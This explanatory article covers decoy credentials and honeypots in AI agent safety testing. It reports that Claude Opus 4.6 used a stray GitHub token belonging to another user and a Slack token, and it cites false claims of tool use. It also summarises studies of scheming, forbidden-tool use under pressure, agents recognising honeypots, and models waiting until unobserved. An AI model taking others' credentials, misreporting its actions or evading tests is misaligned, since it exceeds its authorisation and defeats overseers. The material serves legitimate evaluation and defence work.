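# Decoy credentials and honeypot assets in AI agent safety tests

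## What decoy credentials are and why evaluators use them

A decoy credential is a fake or powerless password, key or access token that someone plants to see who uses it. In AI safety testing, evaluators leave one within reach of an AI agent, give the agent an ordinary task, and see whether it uses the credential without permission. The method comes from computer security, where defenders have planted false files and accounts for intruders since at least the 1980s.

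### Agents, credentials and authorisation

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an interface to other software. Where a chatbot would suggest a fix for a faulty program, an agent edits the files, runs the program and uploads the result to the team's code repository. Uploading usually requires a credential, which is a secret that grants access, such as a password, an API key (a string that identifies one program to another) or an access token (which stands in for a login that someone has already completed).

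A computer that receives a credential checks whether it is valid, but not whether the holder ought to have it, just as a colleague's office key turns the lock for anyone who picks it up. People decide who is authorised to use a credential, through the wording of a task, an employer's rules or ownership. Decoy tests concern cases where a credential opens something its holder does not have permission to open.

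Evaluators normally run the agent in a sandbox. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes sandboxes as isolated environments that allow safe testing while restricting access to outside systems and data. The restriction can fail. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems.

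A decoy and the system or scenario around it form a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. Some decoys, which security writers call canary tokens, also send an alert when someone uses them. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser gives the example of a key to Amazon's cloud service placed in what looks like an old backup file. The key unlocks nothing, but if a thief copies the file and tries the key, the owner gets a message.

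### Origins in computer security

In August 1986 an intruder broke into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and the staff decided to watch him instead of shutting him out. They printed his keystrokes and traced his connections to a German city, but he never stayed on the line long enough for technicians to find the individual telephone. As Stoll (1988) described in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, he and his colleagues then made bait in the form of several files of invented memos, full of government jargon, about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. The intruder found the files and read them for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States sent a letter requesting documents from a secretary who existed only in the bait.

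Stoll had set the permissions on those files so that only their owner and the system manager could read them, and an alarm showed who did. The intruder needed stolen privileges to open them, so reading them was itself evidence of a break-in.

This kind of bait got its name in February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros proposed "honeytokens" in the mailing-list thread *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (2003). He asked why defenders used only decoy machines and networks when decoy accounts and documents would also work. Lance Spitzner, a honeypot specialist who took part in the thread, described the idea that July in an article on Symantec's website (2003). His best-known example is a hospital record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. The hospital has no such patient, so no doctor or nurse has a reason to open the record, and anyone who does is probably snooping. He also suggested planting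 a different bogus login in each senior manager's email, so that an attempt to use one would show whose mail the intruder had been reading.

These decoys all work because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. A hospital with thousands of records and hundreds of authorised readers will struggle to write a rule that separates snooping from work, but it can flag anyone who opens a decoy record, because nobody's work requires it.

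The principle holds better for some decoys than for others. Zeltser warns that planted web links cause the most false alarms, because people click on links and automated programs fetch any address they find. Spitzner did not treat a touched decoy as proof of bad intent. An employee who copies a fake research plan may be stealing it, or may be confused and looking in the wrong place, and the employer needs other evidence to tell which. Both cautions matter more when an AI agent's job includes going through unfamiliar files.

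### Catching attackers and testing models

Attackers now use agents as well, and defenders have adapted their decoys. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes deliberately vulnerable servers that Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI hacking, put on the public internet. The text the servers displayed contained hidden messages for language models, such as a request to return a meaningless command. Conventional attack programs ignore such requests because they do not understand prose. A person could comply, but only after several seconds of reading and typing, whereas the agents Palisade tested beforehand typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A fitting reply that came too fast for a person therefore suggested that the attacker was an agent.

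In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and eight of these, roughly one in a million, may have come from AI agents. In one of these, the visitor obeyed the hidden message but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested a human.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give a later count for the same project: over 21 million attempts by early 2026, and 14 possible agents, of which three had passed both checks. They take the low figures to mean that autonomous hacking agents exist but are not yet a significant force. That inference is weak, as they partly concede, because most of the traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets. A decoy server elsewhere on the internet could not have recorded the September 2025 campaign that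 opens their report, in which agents did 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on around thirty organisations.

Later decoys are more elaborate. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attack agents, describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services during an attack based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap, which feeds the agent false responses that build on one another. The paper also cites work in which researchers let attack agents skip any machine they suspected was a honeypot.

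Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that organisations also use decoys to monitor their own agents. An agent employed to review code, for example, should never access a decoy outside the scope of that job. If it does, an outsider may have hijacked it, an insider may have reconfigured it for an unauthorised purpose, or it may have strayed on its own. The alert would be the same in each case, so it would not identify the cause.

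An evaluator's decoy can look identical to a defender's but serve a different purpose. A defender uses decoys to identify unknown attackers, and learns very little on a day when nobody touches them. An evaluator chooses the model, writes the task and builds the environment, then uses the decoy to see how the model behaves. The result is a proportion of runs, so a run in which the agent finds the key and leaves it alone counts as much as one in which the agent uses it.

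The evaluator also gives up part of the defender's advantage, because the task itself gives the agent a legitimate reason to be near the decoy, though not to use it. The task therefore has to contain some temptation, meaning features that give the agent a motive to use the decoy without permitting it to. The decoy also needs believability, meaning that it is hard to tell from the real thing. Credentials have an advantage here because, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe of attackers, they cannot find out whether a fake credential works without using it and setting off the alert. When a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness.

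### A token that belonged to someone else

The behavior these tests look for has already occurred with real credentials. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on its tests of the model. Anthropic's staff had provisionally used late training versions of the model for internal work, and one of the tasks was to make a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model had no login there. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched, found a GitHub access token that somebody had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

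In another incident, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found an authorisation token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running. It used the token to ask a bot its question in a public channel, posting from its user's account.

Evaluators distinguish access, which is looking at or reaching for something outside the given scope, from misuse, which is using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task permits. The GitHub case is misuse on almost any reading, because the token was someone else's and asking the user would have solved the problem. The Slack case is less clear. The token gave access to the account of the person the model was working for, and the model had deliberately been given broad permissions on that computer. One can still object to a model posting in public under its user's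 name without asking, but the objection depends on what those permissions covered.

In both incidents, the model seems to have been trying to complete its task rather than commit sabotage, though it took a route it should have left alone. Anthropic's review of transcripts from the model's training likewise found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task.

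### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount a capability finding from April 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. Using the GitHub token took hardly any skill by comparison, but the choice to use it was troubling. When Anthropic announced Siren, a test that leaves credentials outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, it asked of an agent that can escape, "will it choose to?", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

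Asking a model what it would do with someone else's token is easier than testing it but less reliable, because how a model talks is a poor guide to how it acts. In a small pilot, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a sandboxed desktop with ordinary office software and saw some kinds of cooperation with harmful requests that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversation. The training transcripts also contained claims to have used tools that had failed or that the model had never called. If a model can be wrong about what it just did, its predictions about what it would do deserve little weight.

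Watching ordinary use is better evidence, since the conduct is real. Anthropic did this too. It collected hundreds of observations from staff, and it ran an automated monitor over about a tenth of the model's actions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The monitor found further cases of aggressive token-taking, which Anthropic describes as occasional. What such monitoring cannot easily supply is a rate, because misuse in ordinary work depends on two things at once:

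*misuse per task = share of tasks that offer an opportunity × share of opportunities that the agent takes*

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent comes across a usable stray credential in one task out of a thousand and misuses it one time in ten. Misuse then occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator would have to monitor about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the evaluator instead plants a credential in every run and makes sure that the agent finds it, 29 runs give the same chance.

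A decoy test does not measure the first factor, so it cannot by itself show how often misuse occurs in real use. Its measurement of the second factor applies to real work only if the agent treats a staged opportunity as it would a real one.

Staged tests can also miss rare events. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 made around 100,000 queries to the model from about 750 scenario descriptions, and the company wrote that testing on this scale was guaranteed to miss some very rare failures. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of the model for sabotage of safety research, raised a different concern, that a model might hold back until it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, or until some other trigger appeared. More runs help find rare failures, but they don't help with a model that waits for those conditions.

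Still, a staged test allows comparisons that anecdotes do not. Anthropic altered a set of desktop environments so that the proper solution to each task was impossible and an obviously unwanted one was readily available, such as taking credentials to get past a login page without asking. Opus 4.6 took these opportunities slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it resorted more often to other unapproved workarounds. For example, when a task called for forwarding an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote and sent the email itself. Reports from the pilot could not have separated these two tendencies, because nobody had counted the opportunities that each model passed up.

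### Noticing, reading, using and reporting

"The agent took the bait" can mean that the agent noticed a decoy, read it or used it, and a test can record each of these separately. An agent notices a decoy when, for example, the file's name appears in a list the agent has requested. This is worth recording even if the agent goes no further, because an agent that never saw the credential cannot have resisted it. An agent reads a decoy when it opens the file and sees the secret. This may be innocent for an agent that repairs software, because settings files often contain credentials and the agent has to open them to do its work. An agent uses a decoy when it presents the credential to a system to gain access, and it is then hard to avoid asking whether the agent had permission.

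Reporting, which means telling the user or the credential's owner about the credential, can accompany any of the other acts. One agent may cross a line by using a key but disclose this in its closing summary. Another may rightly leave the key alone but never mention it, so a live secret stays exposed. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that in Siren, Anthropic counted looking outside the sandbox separately from misusing what was there, and in some runs gave the model a tool for reporting the flaw to the people in charge of the sandbox. If Opus 4.6 had stopped once it found the misplaced GitHub token and told its user where the token was, Anthropic would have had a useful security report.

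## How a decoy credential is built and made believable

An evaluator who plants a decoy credential has to decide what will respond when an agent tries to use it. The decoy can be a string that no service accepts, a live key to an account with no permissions, or a key that works only with a simulated service.

A dead string is an invented value in the right format. It is very easy to make and gives no access to anything. If the evaluator records the agent's actions, the record will show whether the agent copied the string into a command or a message. Without that record, the evaluator learns nothing, because a real service rejects the string as it would a mistyped key and notifies nobody. Even with a record, the evaluator can't see what the agent would have done with access. An agent that tries the dead string once and moves on might have used a working key to read one file or to copy a whole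 database.

A live key with no permissions belongs to a real account, so the provider recognises it, logs the request and then refuses it. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes keys of this kind for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The log shows which function the holder called, from which internet address and with what software, so even failed attempts can be informative. Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, posted such keys on public websites every half hour for about a week. Most people who tried a key attempted one or two actions and gave up, while some ran scripts that attempted everything an AWS key can do. The experiment did not reveal what either group would have done with real access.

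A simulated service can accept the key and return invented records, so the evaluator can watch what the agent does with its access. The agent might read a single record and stop, change settings, or report that the key works. But the evaluator then has to make every reply from the service convincing, as well as the key.

### From creation to alert

Bourke and Grzelak built a system called SPACECRAB at the software company Atlassian to produce decoy AWS keys in bulk. If a defender wants a decoy key for a server that builds the company's software, SPACECRAB creates one in an otherwise empty AWS account and attaches a policy that denies every action on every resource. It stores the key's unique identifier in a database, along with where the key will go and who is responsible for it.

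An AWS key consists of an identifier and a secret, and a user needs both. The defender saves the decoy pair in a file on the server. The free service described in Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* supplies the pair in a file that looks like an ordinary AWS credentials file. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also suggests adding the decoy as a backup profile inside a genuine credentials file, where the other profiles make it more believable.

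Where a decoy key is placed strongly affects how often it is used. When Bourke and Grzelak leaked keys on a code-hosting site, strangers used 82% of them, each about 30 minutes after it appeared. On a site for sharing snippets of text, strangers used 9% within the week, and nobody tried a key in the first 12 hours. The keys gave the same access in both places, so the rate of use depends on the setting as well as on who finds the key.

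When an intruder finds the file on the build server and uses the key to request a list of the company's stored data, AWS returns an error and logs the refused request. The sample log entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* contains the user's name and the key's identifier, which tie the request to one credential. SPACECRAB searches each new log file for identifiers in its database. When it finds a match, it combines the log entry with the key's stored location and owner and sends an alert by email or to the owner's pager.

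Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an April 2025 attack in which someone stole secrets from the software company's code repositories and ran a tool to check which were valid. One was a decoy AWS key, and the check set off an alert. Grafana had planted separate keys for the whole organisation and for individual repositories, so the alert also showed where the attacker had got in.

The alert is delayed long enough for an agent to finish a short task before it arrives. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quotes documentation that gives an average log delay of about five minutes, with no guarantee, and Thinkst warns its users to expect between 2 and 30 minutes. A few kinds of request have also failed to reach the log. As a second check, Thinkst reads an AWS report that lists when each key was last active and on which service. AWS produces this report at most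 once every four hours, and the report omits the holder's address and the exact action. Even with both checks, an informed observer can recognise some decoy keys without using them.

### Inside a sealed sandbox

A decoy AWS key works only if its holder can connect to AWS, which an agent in a sealed sandbox cannot do. If the agent tries the key, the request never arrives, so AWS writes no log entry and nobody gets an alert. The agent also sees a connection error instead of a refusal from AWS, so the evaluator cannot find out how it would have reacted to being refused.

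Opening a connection for the alert would weaken the isolation that protects outside systems, so the evaluator can instead put an imitation of the service inside the sandbox. A small program answers at the address where the agent expects to find the service and records every request. The evaluator gets the full request immediately, rather than a summary some minutes later, and can decide whether the imitation accepts the key, refuses it or reports that the service is down.

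*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents recognise simulated services. Its coding agents could reach only the application under test and the server that connected them to their language model. The agents' instructions included this restriction, which explained why they had no internet access but also gave them a reason to suspect that the environment was artificial.

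### Inert values and fingerprints

A decoy credential can be left on a machine where people do real work if someone copies a folder or a run crashes before the clean-up. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, the documentation of a commercial tool for testing agents, describes a decoy that no service ever issued or connected to an account, so a forgotten copy is harmless. A live key with no permissions is nearly as safe, but an administrator could mistakenly change its policy and give it access.

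Each decoy credential has a value unique to one test, so an evaluator who finds it somewhere can tell which test it came from. An agent may encode a key before sending it, as programs often do with data, so Dreadnode's software reverses common encodings before searching for decoys. The software also keeps a register of every decoy and prevents an assessment from being closed until all of them have been removed.

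A customer that plants a decoy in its own systems can register a fingerprint of the value without telling the testers the value itself. The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and the calculation is impractical to reverse. To check an agent's output, software picks out the strings that might be the decoy, hashes each one and compares the results with the registered fingerprint. A match means the agent has revealed the planted value. Someone who steals the register of fingerprints cannot work out from it which credentials are decoys.

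Dreadnode's values begin with "DN-CANARY", which makes them easy to find and remove, but the agent can also see that label. The label does little harm in a test of whether an outsider can trick an agent into passing on data, but it would ruin a test of whether the agent chooses to use a stray key. Grafana Labs instead advises people planting their own decoys to choose a name that blends in, such as AWS_API_CREDS rather than CANARY_TOKEN_AWS. Evaluators can do this and still fingerprint the decoy, because a hash works equally well on an unlabelled value.

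### Two measures of believability

"Looks real" is hard to test until someone says what counts as telling the difference. In 2009, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, borrowed a method from cryptography. An observer receives two documents. One is the decoy, and the other comes at random from a collection of authentic documents. The observer has to pick the authentic one, using only what is in the two documents. A decoy is perfect when

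*probability that the observer picks the authentic document = 1/2*

which is what the observer would achieve by tossing a coin. The definition makes it possible to show that a decoy is bad: find any person or program that does reliably better than half. It is much harder to show that a decoy is good, because a cleverer observer may come along.

Suppose an evaluator writes ten decoy settings files and carelessly leaves the word "example" in three of the keys. An observer who knows to look for the word gets those three right and guesses on the other seven, for an expected success rate of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, well above the 0.5 expected with perfect decoys. Because a single habit can expose several decoys, Bowen and colleagues also ask for variability, which means that an observer who has seen all the earlier decoys still has only a one-half chance of judging the next one correctly.

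*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) extended the idea to more than two candidates. Websites store passwords in hashed form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover them by hashing likely guesses until one matches. In this scheme, the website stores each user's real password among several fake ones, called honeywords. A separate computer, the honeychecker, stores the position of the real password in each list but not the password itself. If someone logs in with a honeyword, the honeychecker raises an alarm, because the user never knew that word and only a thief would have it.

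The thief sees all *k* candidate passwords for an account and can try one or walk away. Juels and Rivest call a method of making honeywords ε-flat if ε is the highest chance a thief who tries one can have of picking the real one. If all *k* candidates are equally plausible, ε is 1/*k*, and they call the method perfectly flat. They recommend *k* = 20, which gives a thief who tries one a 5% chance of getting in and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

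The same calculation applies to a file of four AWS keys, one of which is genuine. If all four are equally plausible, a thief has a one-in-four chance of picking the genuine key. If one decoy is labelled "test", the thief can discard it, and the chance rises to one in three. If another decoy is dated before the company existed, the thief can discard that too, and the chance rises to one in two, as in the game that Bowen and colleagues defined.

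Real honeywords were much less flat than this. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) tested four of Juels and Rivest's methods on 104 million leaked passwords from ten collections. With 19 honeywords beside each real password, a basic attack found the real one on the first guess 29 to 33% of the time. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised this to between 34 and 49%. The real passwords stood out because the methods made honeywords by replacing parts of them at random, which is not how people choose passwords.

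Security staff can tolerate imperfect decoys. Juels and Rivest note that a one-in-four chance of catching each attempt may be enough, because a thief with a stolen file will usually try many accounts and one alarm reveals the theft. Evaluators have less room for error because they want to measure how often an agent misuses a key. Suppose an agent would use a real stray key in 10% of runs, but recognises the decoy in 40% of runs and then always leaves it alone. If recognition is independent of its willingness to use keys, the evaluator will measure a rate of 6% (0.6 × 10%) and think the agent safer than it is.

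### What the surrounding files give away

In the game that Bowen and colleagues defined, the observer may use only information inside the two documents. Before an agent tries a key in a settings file, however, it may also read the program that is supposed to use the key, the file's change history and the team's notes. If no program refers to the key, or if every file in the folder has the same creation time, the agent has evidence that the key was planted. A decoy can therefore be obvious to an agent even if it is perfect under the formal definition.

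Wang and colleagues found that a simulated attacker who knew a few personal details about the user, such as a name and a birthday, identified the real password on the first guess 57 to 68% of the time. If the candidates include john1981 and john4627, an attacker who knows the user was born in 1981 can easily pick the first, though neither looks odd by itself. Bowen and colleagues anticipated this use of outside information when they ranked attackers by sophistication. They wrote that a moderately capable attacker might look up the name on a decoy account in a public directory to see whether the person exists.

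Both games also guarantee that one of the candidates is real, but tests often don't. Every credential in a sandbox may be fake, along with the colleagues, the company and the deadline. An agent may therefore ask whether anything around it is real, rather than which of two keys is authentic, and that question is more about evaluation awareness than about the quality of the key.

A thief who passes up an account gets nothing from it, and Juels and Rivest leave such cases out when they calculate flatness. In an agent test, however, leaving the key alone may be the right behaviour. The record looks the same whether the agent declined because the key belonged to somebody else or because it recognised the decoy.

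Bowen and colleagues also require a decoy to be obvious to the legitimate user, who should not waste time on it, but not to the intruder. This is difficult to apply to an agent under test, which is both the legitimate user of the workspace and the possible intruder. The agent should still be able to recognise that the key belongs to someone else. If that is unclear, it may use the key in good faith, and the test will have measured its confusion.

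The files around a decoy credential deserve as much effort as the credential itself. For one trial, Bowen and colleagues filled three invented users' folders with genuine files from personal accounts, changing the names to match. The accounts held 50 to 100 files in total. The researchers added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords" and "Gmail AccountInfo", then posted login details for the machines on internet forums to attract strangers. Twenty people visited in the first week, and almost all of them opened decoys among their first few files. Five set off an alarm, including some who tried to log in to the email accounts named in the decoys.

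Those five presumably believed the credentials were real, or at least thought them worth trying. Some of the other fifteen may have suspected a trap, but the researchers expected that others were just curious and would never use a stranger's password. Use of a decoy is evidence that it was believable, but a decoy may go unused either because it was unconvincing or because the people who found it were honest.

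### Agents as judges of simulated services

Honeyval tests whether AI agents can recognize a honeypot. Vero and colleagues used a language model to simulate 16 small web applications, including a discussion forum, a shopping cart and a store for credit-card details. The model received each application's interface specification and wrote every reply, with no real application running. The researchers then gave agents a hacking goal, such as changing the administrator's password. They warned the agents that the application might be a honeypot and told them to report it and leave if they believed it was.

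The researchers used four agents. Two were versions of their own simple agent, one running on Gemini 3 Flash and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were Claude Code and Gemini CLI, ready-made coding agents from Anthropic and Google. Each agent faced simulations by five language models, with five repetitions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly reported a honeypot. The averages are unweighted means of the five published rates.

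| Agent | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 19% | 11% |
| Claude Code | 4% | 31% | 15% |
| Simple agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 28% | 22% |
| Gemini CLI | 38% | 60% | 49% |

Across all combinations, the agents recognised 24% of the simulations. Gemini CLI, which looks like the best judge, was also quick to suspect real software. As a control, Vero and colleagues had the agents attack working versions of the same applications. In one comparison, Gemini CLI reported a honeypot in 33% of runs against simulations and 26% of runs against real applications. These figures can be converted into the measure that Bowen and colleagues proposed. If Gemini CLI were given one simulated and one real application, the one it reported would count as the fake, and a coin toss would decide if it reported both or neither. It would then identify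 the real one with probability (1 + 0.33 − 0.26) / 2 = 0.535, which is barely better than chance.

The agents recognised cruder honeypots with fixed response rules at what the researchers call an overwhelming rate. Gemini CLI also reported a suspected honeypot in 97% and 99% of runs against two other crude imitations, which the researchers had adapted from an existing package called Trapster. Using the same rate of false suspicion, the coin-toss calculation gives about 86%.

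These results are encouraging for decoy credentials, but indirect. The agents were told to attack and warned about honeypots. An agent doing office work has neither instruction, so it might be less suspicious. It might also suspect a trap without saying so, and a count of reported suspicions would miss that. Honeyval also measures how believable a service is, not how believable a key left in a file is.

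Agents that suspected a service was simulated often cited replies that contradicted earlier ones or did not fit the specification, and they repeatedly mentioned slow answers and timeouts. The simulations were slow, with median delays between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds depending on the model. But slower simulations were not clearly easier to detect, and neither were those that failed more of the ordinary tests of whether the application worked, so the reasons agents gave may not be what made them suspicious.

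Giving the simulating models extra tactics made the simulations less convincing. When Vero and colleagues told the models to persuade attackers that the application was secure, average detection rose from 24% to 45%. When they told the models to include hidden instructions that might trick the agent into revealing who had sent it, detection reached 50%, partly because the models put them even into replies to harmless requests.

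Memory also had a large effect. In one variant, the researchers tried to save effort by showing the simulating model earlier exchanges only when a second model judged that it needed them. Gemini CLI's detection rate rose from 38% to 66%, and the share of ordinary tests that the simulation passed fell from 97% to 61%. An evaluator who puts a simulated service behind a decoy key has the same problem, because if the agent logs in, creates a file and asks for it a minute later, the file has to be there.

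## How the task gives the agent a reason to use the decoy

An agent with no use for a decoy key will probably leave it alone, however real it looks. A designer can make the decoy more or less tempting by changing four things: whether the agent can finish the task without it, whether the agent has a goal that conflicts with its instructions, how clearly the instructions say what the agent may use, and how much urgency or other pressure they apply. Each of these also affects how to interpret the agent's use of the decoy.

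### One task in several versions

Suppose a company asks an agent to deploy version 2.4 of its booking website. The agent has a deployment token that can only replace the website's files. A neighbouring folder belonging to a colleague, Priya, contains her administrator token, which can change anything on the company's servers. The evaluator has invented the company, the servers and Priya. The instructions don't mention Priya or her token.

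In the basic version, the agent can finish the task with the deployment token. It uploads the files, automatic checks run for twenty minutes, and the new site goes live. Priya's token would let the agent skip the checks, so this version tests whether it will use somebody else's access just to save time.

Suppose version 2.4 also needs a change to the customer database, which the deployment token does not permit. The agent should do the part it can and then explain what is missing. This variant of the task tests whether the agent will leave the job unfinished rather than exceed its access. The agent needs some way to stop and report, because otherwise the evaluator can't learn whether it would have asked for help.

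Designers can misjudge whether a task is solvable. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 400 scenarios and intended every task to have an honest solution. When people rated 40 of them from 1 to 4, the settings averaged 3.83 for plausibility, but the tasks averaged only 2.70 for solvability. If the honest route to deploying the website is broken by accident, an evaluator may think the agent took a shortcut to save effort when it had no other way to finish. Someone should therefore complete the task with the narrow token before any agent tries it.

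To test a conflicting goal, the designer returns to the solvable version and adds a line to the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's request. The line might tell the agent that its long-term goal is to remain the company's deployment agent. Priya's token could create a permanent administrator account for the agent, which would serve that goal but has nothing to do with version 2.4. The evaluator must record what the agent did with the token, because an agent that used it only to skip the checks might have done the same without the goal.

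The basic version leaves the scope unstated, so it tests the agent's judgement about other people's credentials. An agent that uses Priya's token may have assumed that it could use any folder it could open. The designer can rule out that excuse by adding, "Use only the deployment token. If you need more access, stop and ask." An agent that still uses Priya's token is breaking a plain instruction. If far fewer agents use the token after this change, many of the earlier cases probably came from poor assumptions about scope rather than readiness to break a rule. According to the announcement quoted by ETV Bharat, recent Claude models in Anthropic's Siren test looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules.

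To add urgency, the designer might say that the site must be live by five o'clock because customers can't pay until it is. This measures how much a deadline changes the agent's choice, provided the honest route can still meet it. If the agent starts at ten to five and the checks take twenty minutes, the deadline is impossible to meet honestly. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes a test that deliberately combines urgency with impossibility. It pairs a strict rule, such as no air travel, with a task such as an urgent arrival, so that the only feasible or efficient route breaks the rule. Such a test can show that agents break the rule under pressure, but not how much of the effect is due to urgency rather than impossibility.

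### Two controls

In one control, the user writes that Priya has agreed to lend her token for this deployment, and everything else stays the same. The designer should use the version with the database change, because in the basic version even an agent with permission has little need of the token. If the agent uses the token in 90% of runs with permission and 9% without, it can evidently find the token and make it work, and it usually refrains when it lacks permission. But if it uses the token in only 5% of runs with permission, a rate of 4% without permission is almost no evidence of restraint. The file may be too hard to find, the imitation server may be rejecting the token, or the agent may suspect a trap.

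The other control removes the decoy and leaves Priya's folder in place. If the agent opens the folder in 40% of runs when the token is there and 38% when it isn't, it is looking around out of habit, and opening the folder is poor evidence of temptation. These runs also show what the agent does when there is nothing to take. It might ask for help, falsely report success, or find another workaround that a test focused on the token would miss.

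### Models with an assigned goal

*AutoHoney*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies temptation in real software. The researchers built an automated pipeline that generates honeypots, varies their settings and evaluates the results. They placed these honeypots in four codebases in production use, whereas most earlier tests used artificial environments. They were looking for scheming, in which a model covertly acts on a goal that conflicts with its designers' aims. For example, it might sabotage an oversight mechanism while supposedly tidying up code.

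The researchers used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a trait in order to study it. They supplied the goal through the system prompt, documents planted in the codebase or other cues in the code, and varied how strongly it nudged the model. They then did a manual ablation on several frontier models, changing or removing individual features of the set-up to see which ones mattered.

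The presence of a goal, the intensity of the threat and the scope of the task all strongly predicted how often the models schemed, while urgency had a limited effect. "Scope" presumably means how much the task covers, not how clearly the instructions state the agent's permissions. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and models schemed at substantial rates to promote mechanical pencils, advance environmental causes and fund libraries. They usually schemed less when they recognised a test, with some notable exceptions.

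The abstract gives no rates, but Ruan and colleagues report rates for a similar comparison. They ran their scenarios with and without a long-term goal, and with and without pressure, meaning threatened consequences such as the end of the agent's contract. The models schemed in 22 to 32% of runs without either. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A goal alone raised the rates to 74–81%, and adding pressure to a goal raised them little further.

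The differences between these settings are more reliable than the rates themselves, because a language model judged the runs and tended to over-report scheming. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge flagged every run that people had called scheming. It was correct on 83% of the runs it flagged and on 83% of the sample overall. Those two figures can be equal only if the judge flagged every run in the sample.

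When an agent pursues an assigned goal, it can also be unclear how far it is just following instructions. Ruan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent's assigned long-term goal is to establish persistent access to a bank's systems and make itself hard to remove. An agent that seeks such access is partly doing what it was told. The same doubt applies to the mechanical pencils, since a model with no attachment to pencils might promote them because it read the system prompt as an instruction to do so. Goals that come from planted documents are more informative on this point, because a document in a codebase is not an order from the operator.

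Even if the model treats the goal as its own, the experiment measures only what it does once it has that goal:

*rate of scheming for a goal = share of models in use that have the goal × share of those that act on it when they can*

Suppose 75% of models with such a goal would scheme when they got the chance. If one model in a hundred had the goal, 0.75% of all models would scheme given the chance, and if one in a million had it, fewer than one in a million would. AutoHoney and SchemeArena give every tested model such a goal by design, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth. They can help estimate the danger if training ever produced such a goal by accident.

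### Pressure in PropensityBench

An agent can also misuse access without any goal beyond finishing its task. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PropensityBench*, using 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself. Each scenario offers a safe tool and a forbidden one. The agent's instructions present both as able to complete the task, but name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always fails, and the error message attributes the failure to the software behind the tool rather than the agent's request, so that the agent won't try to repair it.

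If the agent has not used the forbidden tool after twelve turns, or if it gives up sooner, it receives the first of twelve messages urging it to finish. Each message is more pressing than the last, and the senders rise from automated systems to senior executives and board members. The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own future, offers of power, and signs that oversight was weakening. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has gone through all twelve messages.

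The table shows the share of scenarios in which selected models used the forbidden tool. The last column shows the share when the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
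| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in over 99% of cases on average. The tool's name still had an effect, even though the tool did the same thing and carried the same warnings under either name. This suggests that a decoy credential's file name affects the test result as well as the disguise. An agent may treat "priya-admin-token" and "deploy-token-2" quite differently, and using the second is more plausibly an honest mistake.

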